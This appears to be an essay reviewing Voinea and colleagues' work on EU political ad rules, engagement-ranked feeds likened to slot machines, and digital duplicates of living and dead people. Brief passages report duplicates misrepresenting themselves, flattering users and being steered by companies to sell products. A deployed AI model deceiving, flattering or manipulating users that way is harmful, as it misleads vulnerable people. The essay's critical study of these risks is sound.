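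Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) is much gloomier. Who Targets Me, which campaigns for more transparent political ads, calculates that the far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75% of the roughly €14 million that German parties and other political actors spent on online ads before the 2025 federal election. The Greens spent around ten times as much. The group concludes that the loss of ads hurt the centre and probably helped shape the result in Saxony-Anhalt. The spending figures show who gave up the most advertising, but not that anyone lost votes as a result.

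Enforcement has also been patchy. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes systemic failures by social media platforms during Hungary's April 2026 election. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports a similar problem in Ireland.

Old ads have become harder to find as well. Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* said that past EU election ads would stay public, subject to its retention policies. By the end of that month, Google's transparency tool no longer showed any of them, according to 404 Media's *Google Just Removed Seven Years of Political Advertising History from 27 Countries*. An archive does little to guarantee anyone's right if the company that sold the ads can take it offline. The Commission called a meeting for 4 November 2026 to review early experience with the law, according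 to its page on the *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

### Feeds as slot machines

Politicians in the EU can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, and Dachwitz reports that how those posts are ranked now matters more than before. Voinea's objection to ranked feeds comes from *Digital Slot Machines*, her paper with Marin and Vică. The paper is the "step back from AI" she announced only in that it isn't about chatbots. The systems that rank posts are still AI in the ordinary technical sense, because they learn from data to predict what each user will respond to.

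Voinea and colleagues call a feed an attentional scaffold, meaning a designed object or system that systematically steers people's attention. Many scaffolds are helpful, such as an alarm that reminds someone of a colleague's birthday or an ambulance siren that gets drivers out of the way. A scaffold is hostile if its design serves someone else's interests and harms the user's, as when a supermarket arranges its shelves to encourage impulse buying. A satnav that sends a driver the wrong way because of a fault is harmful but not hostile, since nobody intended the error or gains from it.

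Their model of a hostile scaffold is the slot machine, which keeps people playing through intermittent rewards. Suppose that one post in ten is worth seeing. If the good post were always the tenth, a user could stop after it, knowing that the next nine would be dull. If instead each post has an independent one-in-ten chance of being good, there is never an obvious place to stop, because the next post is always as likely to be good as the last. The user also learns very little from a run of dull posts. Ten in a row would prove that a fixed pattern had changed, but when the order is random, any ten posts have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of all being dull, so the user keeps scrolling.

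The rewards are social approval, such as likes and comments, and posts that stir strong emotions. The paper cites work by Lindström and colleagues on more than a million posts by over 4,000 people, which found that users' behaviour fits a model in which people try to maximise rewards.

### From emotion to distraction to outrage

Emotions direct attention to things that might matter, such as a speeding car. Happiness tends to widen attention, whereas fear and anger narrow it to whatever caused them. Voinea and colleagues argue that a ranking system that favours engaging posts will therefore tend to distract people from what they meant to do, and that this weakens self-control and makes people judge a person or an event by a single feature.

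A slot machine does this to one player at a time, but a feed connects its users. For example, a video might show a café owner shouting at a customer. One viewer gets angry and posts an insult, and her friends like it. Others see that people like them are angry and become angry too, partly out of loyalty to the group. The ranking system detects this activity and shows the video to more people. By evening thousands want the café to close, and few have asked what happened before the filming started. The paper calls this shared attention and argues that it produces punishments out of proportion to the offence. The same process can also be useful. In the paper's example, shared anger brings professors together to protest against a government's refusal to raise their wages.

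### Is the comparison fair?

A casino deliberately sets how often its machines pay out, whereas a ranking system puts the posts it predicts will be most engaging first. If its predictions were perfect, every post would be engaging and the rewards wouldn't be intermittent, so the dull posts may simply be prediction errors. Voinea and colleagues say that platforms build their algorithms around intermittent rewards, but they also say that the algorithms only look for patterns that maximise engagement and are not made "per se" to keep users hooked. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because intention distinguishes a hostile scaffold from a faulty satnav.

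They could reply that companies choose features such as infinite scrolling because they keep people online, and that a system rewarded for engagement might learn to space out the good posts without anyone planning it. This seems right, but a casino can only profit if its players lose money on average, whereas a platform can profit from a user who gets what she came for. The paper accepts that some people use social media to pursue their own goals, so "hostile" is a better description of what a feed does to certain users than of feeds in general.

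The evidence in the paper fits this more modest claim. In one survey, 36% of American teenagers said they spent too much time on social media, and in another, 32% of adults said so, so most people in each group did not. According to a third source, 64% of Facebook users regretted their use of it. Reports of regret are good evidence that something is wrong, but they don't show whether intermittent rewards are the cause. To test that, researchers would need to change the pattern of rewards for some users and compare them with others.

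Voinea and colleagues would most like platforms to optimise for something other than engagement, but they don't expect this to happen without regulation. They conclude that the burden falls on users, who should learn how platforms work and make money. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that users are up against "armies of engineers". Understanding a system also doesn't always protect people from it, since many gamblers keep playing even though they know the odds favour the casino.

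## What do Voinea's later papers say about relationships with digital duplicates?

In her later papers, Voinea and her co-authors argue that a digital duplicate can provide some of the practical benefits of a relationship, but not what makes a close relationship valuable in itself. They also argue that talking to a duplicate can change the user, for better or worse. Voinea is the first of five authors on the paper about scarcity, the first of four on the one about identity, the third of seven on the one about extending life, and the second of 23 on a set of proposed rules.

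### Does copying people make them less valuable?

In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked whether AI that copies people makes them less valuable. It might if, as many ethicists think, a life is valuable partly because it is scarce. But scarcity can also seem tragic, since it limits how much good anyone can do.

Danaher and Nyholm distinguish two kinds of scarcity. *Instrumental scarcity* is a person's inability to serve many ends at once, or to serve them indefinitely. A good maths teacher can only teach one class at a time, and eventually retires. *Intrinsic scarcity* is the fact that each person is one of a kind, whatever they contribute. Even a conjoined twin who shared many of your experiences couldn't replace you if you died.

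A duplicate could reduce the teacher's instrumental scarcity by teaching ten classes in her manner. That might make her more valuable, or there might be so many copies that each lesson is worth little. But the duplicate doesn't share her point of view, so she remains as intrinsically scarce as before. Time with the real teacher might even seem more special.

Two critics reject the argument from scarcity. Lundgren argues in *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024) that nothing supports the claim that duplicates make people less valuable. Sweeney argues in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness* that duplicates can't make anyone less scarce, but that using them can still undermine the value of being unique. Danaher and Nyholm disagree with Lundgren less than his title suggests, because they only say that the threat is plausible at first sight, and they conclude that intrinsic scarcity survives.

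### Relational scarcity

In their short commentary *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) accept that duplicates don't affect intrinsic scarcity, though they find the distinction between the two kinds of scarcity unclear in places. They then ask how copying people would affect relationships.

They define relational scarcity as the limit on how many meaningful relationships a person can maintain (the quantitative side) and on how deep and good those relationships can be (the qualitative side). Both are limited because people have only so much time, thought and feeling to give.

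Voinea and her co-authors also distinguish two kinds of value a relationship can have. It has instrumental value if it brings practical benefits, such as contacts, entertainment or emotional support, and intrinsic value if it is irreplaceable, for instance because of the history two people share. They propose that intrinsic value requires both partners to experience the relationship subjectively, which usually leaves them with shared memories.

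On these definitions, a duplicate can directly ease the quantitative side. An influencer's duplicate can chat with thousands of followers at once, giving advice the influencer has no time to give and earning the influencer money. It can't directly ease the qualitative side, because it almost certainly lacks the influencer's consciousness, but it might do so indirectly by handling routine conversations and leaving the influencer more time for the people who matter most.

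The paper illustrates this with an example, told in the first person, in which Tom lets his duplicate take over his side of his friendship with Eve. Tom gets nothing of intrinsic value from the friendship, because he isn't experiencing it and may not know what the duplicate tells her. Eve doesn't either, because she is only chatting with an imitation of Tom, which can't return her feelings.

A footnote describes a more promising case. Tom has a lonely grandmother in another country and rarely sees her. Between their video calls she talks to his duplicate, which sends him a summary of each day's conversation. Voinea and colleagues think she may get some additional instrumental value from this arrangement, and that it could be better than some alternatives.

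The cases differ mainly in what the duplicate replaces. Eve loses Tom's company, whereas his grandmother has a duplicate to talk to when she would otherwise have nobody. But she could easily lose Tom's company too. The summary is supposed to keep him involved, but once he has read that she slept well and enjoyed her soup, he may feel that he has caught up with her and skip Sunday's call.

### Where does the freed time go?

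The indirect benefit depends on Tom giving the time he saves to people like Eve. Voinea and her co-authors say only that this might happen and offer no evidence that it would.

The benefit could be small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Tom is awake for 112 hours a week, spends ten of them on routine messages and five with Eve, and hands eight hours of the messages to a duplicate. If he divides the freed time as he does the rest of his week, Eve gets about 24 more minutes. If the duplicate also takes over half an hour of his messages to Eve, she gets less of his time than before. An influencer might well spend all eight hours making more videos, because videos pay.

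Eve also needs time for Tom. If she spends her evenings with duplicates of her favourite singers, it doesn't help much that he is free. The paper considers the time a duplicate saves the person it copies, but the people who talk to it have limited time too, and duplicates are built to take up some of it. Widespread use could make close relationships rarer, even if everyone who owned a duplicate used the saved time well.

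### Does a valuable relationship need two conscious people?

A thought experiment in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (Campbell, Liu and Nyholm, 2025) gives some support to the other premise, that intrinsic value requires shared conscious experience. May and Jay seem to be ideal friends. They hike, play board games and laugh together. But Jay is a philosophical "zombie", meaning he behaves like a person without having any experiences, and May knows this. Most people would probably think her friendship with Jay is worth less than one with an ordinary person.

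However, Jay has other faults. He never chose the friendship and can't leave it, he puts May's needs above everything else, and he often describes events in his life that never happened. Any of these might explain why the friendship seems worse. Even if he had none of these faults, most people would probably still want a friend who could enjoy the hike, but the example would be more convincing if Jay lacked only consciousness. The example also supports a weaker conclusion than Voinea's premise. Campbell, Liu and Nyholm conclude that a relationship with a duplicate of the dead has less intrinsic value than a good human one, but they allow that it might have some.

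Pen friends are a harder case for the premise. Two people who write to each other for forty years may never experience anything at the same moment, yet few would call their friendship merely useful. But each consciously reads and answers the other's letters, so the premise survives if "co-experience" means mutual attention and not just being together. The lack of mutual attention is also what is wrong with Tom's summaries. He may read every word his grandmother said, but she was talking to something else, and he never answered her.

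Voinea and her co-authors mention another difficulty, advanced dementia, as a possible edge case. A man may no longer recognise the daughter who visits him every week, but she would probably say their relationship still matters in itself. The simplest solution is to count their past experiences together. That would also let a relationship keep some intrinsic value after one person has died.

*Non-death loss and GenAI* considers duplicates of people who are still alive but no longer as they were. The proposed rules would require consent from the caregiver and from the person represented or a surrogate, and would require someone to watch for "relational displacement". For example, a daughter might find it easier to spend an evening with a duplicate of her father as he used to be than to visit him as he is now.

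### Can a relationship continue through a duplicate?

Ana, the bereaved daughter in the earlier examples, can't call Marta the way Tom can still call his grandmother. Voinea and her co-authors suggest that in such cases a duplicate might "scaffold" a residue of the relationship's intrinsic value by helping the survivor rehearse shared memories. It might also provide some of the instrumental value, for example by telling jokes the way the dead person did, and here they cite Voinea's article on griefbots. These suggestions are more modest than the article, in which she thought a griefbot could recreate the "we" of a loving relationship.

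The duplicate might also benefit the dead. For example, it might finish the letter of advice a dead father wanted his child to read at 18, which he could want even if he never saw the result. But it can't let him hear the child's piano recital, because he would have to be there to experience it.

Campbell, Liu and Nyholm explain why only a residue is possible. They argue that a relationship with a dead person could continue with a duplicate only if the two were the same individual, and that they are not. To support the first claim, they imagine a mother, Tara, who brings home one of her newborn twins, believing that the other has died. A week later someone secretly swaps the babies. Tara notices nothing, but her relationship with the first twin hasn't continued with the second, so even a nearly perfect likeness isn't enough.

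For the second step, they point out that developers often make a duplicate while the person is still alive, when the two can't be the same individual. It would be mysterious if the program then became Marta when she died, though its code hadn't changed. They also argue that LLMs lack mental states with real content, so a duplicate has no psychology that could continue the person's. That claim is more controversial, but the argument from coexistence doesn't depend on it. The twins example also shows that making a duplicate conscious wouldn't be enough to make it the same person, since the second baby is conscious but isn't the first.

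They suggest that duplicates may still be useful to the bereaved. If Ana's bond with Marta can outlast Marta's death, talking to a duplicate may be one way of maintaining it, like visiting the grave. It would help if the duplicate presented itself as a representation. When Campbell, Liu and Nyholm tried one from the company You, Only Virtual, it sometimes said it had been watching Hitchcock films and sometimes said it was only a "virtual personality".

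In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Voinea and six co-authors, led by Samuel Iglesias, reach a similar position from the point of view of the person copied. They argue that a duplicate may achieve some of the aims of living longer, such as finishing projects or staying present to loved ones, even if it doesn't extend the person's life on the main philosophical accounts of identity. They also suggest that a duplicate might extend a person on relational accounts, which hold that other people partly make someone who they are.

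In one thought experiment, they imagine a person who is about to die in a nuclear strike and can choose to leave a duplicate behind. They think this might be preferable to leaving nothing. In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy*, one of at least ten published responses, Zohny (2025) objects that they make the choice too easy by stipulating that the machine keeps private data secure. A company could gain control of a real duplicate at any point in the future, and might make it sell things to the family or defend causes the person hated. Encryption wouldn't fully prevent this, because anyone who can talk to a duplicate for long enough can train a copy on its answers.

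Zohny adds that the potential harm to the dead is unlimited because a duplicate can last forever. But by the same reasoning, the potential benefits are unlimited too. It also seems unlikely that misuse in the year 2600 would do much harm to someone nobody remembers. His stronger worry is that over the next few decades, relatives who keep talking to a duplicate might slowly come to remember the company's version of the person. This would harm the living whether or not anything can harm the dead.

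### What a duplicate might do to the user

Voinea returns to duplicates of living people in *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity*, written with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp. They ask how a relationship with a duplicate affects the user's practical identity, her sense of who she is and what matters to her. They set aside whether the relationship is real.

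They start from the idea that people get much of this identity from each other. A parent who encourages a child gives the child a secure sense of self and comes to see themselves as a good parent. The philosopher Charles Taylor adds that people go on arguing with their parents in their heads long after the parents have gone. When someone dies, this identity can stop making sense. Some bereaved parents feel that they both are and are not parents. Voinea and her co-authors say that people need an "inhabitable" identity, Emily Postan's term for one that is coherent, sustainable, meaningful and comfortable enough to live with.

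They think that relational duplicates, which imitate someone within a particular relationship, matter more here than task-specific ones, such as those that draft papers. A relational duplicate's character depends on whose messages went into it, so one built from a grandfather's conversations with his granddaughter would differ from one built from his conversations with his drinking companions. Combining different relationships in one duplicate might be a mistake, because a grandmother's duplicate could end up talking to her grandchildren as she once talked to her lovers.

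Relational duplicates could give mourners time to adjust by letting them reshape old habits gradually instead of losing them all at once. They could also preserve the values that mourners developed through their relationship with the person who died. The paper's example is a teenager who has lost her father and may forget how it felt to have him protect and guide her. Hearing his jokes and advice again from a duplicate could remind her of the commitments he instilled.

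This is the same hope Voinea expressed in the griefbot post, where she used a very similar example, but what the duplicate is supposed to preserve has changed. Michael Cholbi objects that photographs and letters convey the dead more vividly, and that mourners want to remember selectively, while a duplicate can produce endless material. Voinea and her co-authors reply that users can choose what goes into the duplicate, and that it can help them remember not only the dead but also who they themselves were, and still are, because of the dead.

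The second reply makes a perfect imitation less important, though accuracy still matters. If the imitation father is much more patient than the real one, the daughter may credit him with a patience she actually learned from her aunt. The first reply conflicts with Voinea and her co-authors' warning elsewhere in the paper that duplicates may simply tell people what they want to hear. A daughter who picks only her father's kindest messages makes that more likely.

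The paper also adds two risks to her identity:

- **Identity stasis.** The duplicate keeps replaying one idealised version of the relationship, so the user stays the person she was in it. Real relationships change. If Marta had lived, she and Ana might have argued about how to bring up Ana's children and both changed their minds, but the duplicate's Marta comes from messages that stop before the children were born.
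- **Identity subversion.** A company uses the duplicate to steer the user's values. In the paper's example, a girl who worries about her weight talks to a duplicate of her dead mother, which starts recommending a slimming tea. Living parents influence their children too, but they usually care about them and have a stake in how they turn out.

Stasis is hard to tell apart from the benefit because in both cases the duplicate keeps an old part of the user's identity going. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, mention Sun Kai, who talks every day with an AI avatar of his dead mother. We can't tell from the habit alone whether he is drawing on what she taught him or avoiding a life without her. How a user acts and feels away from the duplicate might be a better sign. If Ana becomes calmer with her own children after talking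 to it, it has helped her carry that part of her identity into the rest of her life, but if she feels like herself only when she is talking to it, she is probably stuck.

Voinea and her co-authors don't offer a test of this kind, but they suggest that duplicates should support self-reflection and refer users to real people, and that perhaps people should only use them with a trained counsellor or therapist. Such supervision would be a much stronger safeguard than the reminders and disclosures she asked for in 2023. The psychological research they cite is mostly about AI companions in general, so it doesn't show how common either risk would be with a duplicate of someone the user loved.

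### Rules for making and using duplicates

In July 2026, Hurshman and colleagues, with Voinea as second author, proposed rules for duplicates in general. They argue that people should treat duplicates as tools for particular contexts rather than as a general-purpose technology. Their two-tier framework rests on harm and proportionality, which roughly means asking what damage a use might do and whether the expected good justifies the risk. Four values support this: information permission, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. The weight of each can vary between areas such as medicine, education, memorials and entertainment.

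On a natural reading of the framework, daily chats between Tom's grandmother and his duplicate are proportionate if they relieve her loneliness without replacing his calls. If the duplicate uses other people's messages as well as Tom's, he needs their permission. His grandmother should know that she is talking to software and that it sends Tom summaries of their chats. Authenticity is a reason for Tom to tell her himself that her brother has died. Appropriate access might mean that Tom can read the summaries but advertisers can't.

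Danaher and Nyholm had already proposed a permissibility principle in a separate 2024 article. They hold that making and using a duplicate is permissible when five conditions are met:

1. The person copied gives informed consent, which they can later withdraw.
2. The duplicate does at least a little good.
3. People who deal with it know what it is.
4. Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks.
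5. The situation doesn't call for the real person.

They think the fourth condition is the hardest to satisfy, because digital copies spread easily. For the fifth, they give the example of someone who sends a duplicate to chat with their spouse every evening, which they think others could rightly find unacceptable.

The two proposals overlap a great deal, and Nyholm helped to write both. They differ mainly in how they treat a use that falls short in some respect. Danaher and Nyholm claim that meeting all their conditions makes a use permissible, but not that each condition is necessary. So if Tom's grandmother is owed his own company, their principle neither forbids the duplicate nor guarantees that using it is permissible. Hurshman and colleagues can weigh the lack of authenticity against her loneliness and reach a verdict, though two reasonable people might weigh them differently.

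The difference matters more for Ana, because Marta never agreed to be copied. Danaher and Nyholm say that developers should generally get consent before a person dies, or wait for a period such as the 70 years that copyright often lasts after death. Ana probably wouldn't live that long. They allow for possible exceptions, but a framework based on harm and proportionality gives her a more direct argument. She could say that a private griefbot comforts her and does little harm to Marta, although she would still have to explain why Marta's permission doesn't matter more.

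Someone who takes consent more seriously will think this is the wrong question. *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* bases such a right mainly on a person's autonomy and authority, without requiring proof that the simulation causes harm. Suppose a man secretly builds a duplicate of a colleague and talks to it at home. If nobody finds out, it may be hard to identify any harm to her, but he has still made, without her consent, a version of her that answers him whenever he likes.

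Hurshman and colleagues describe their paper as a step towards an international consensus. Its 23 authors include Nyholm and Sweeney, who disagreed about scarcity, and Benjamin Lange, who extended the idea to the limits on a group's size, cohesion and function. So many people can agree more easily on which values matter if they don't have to settle how much weight each one gets, but the answer in a case like Ana's depends on those weights.
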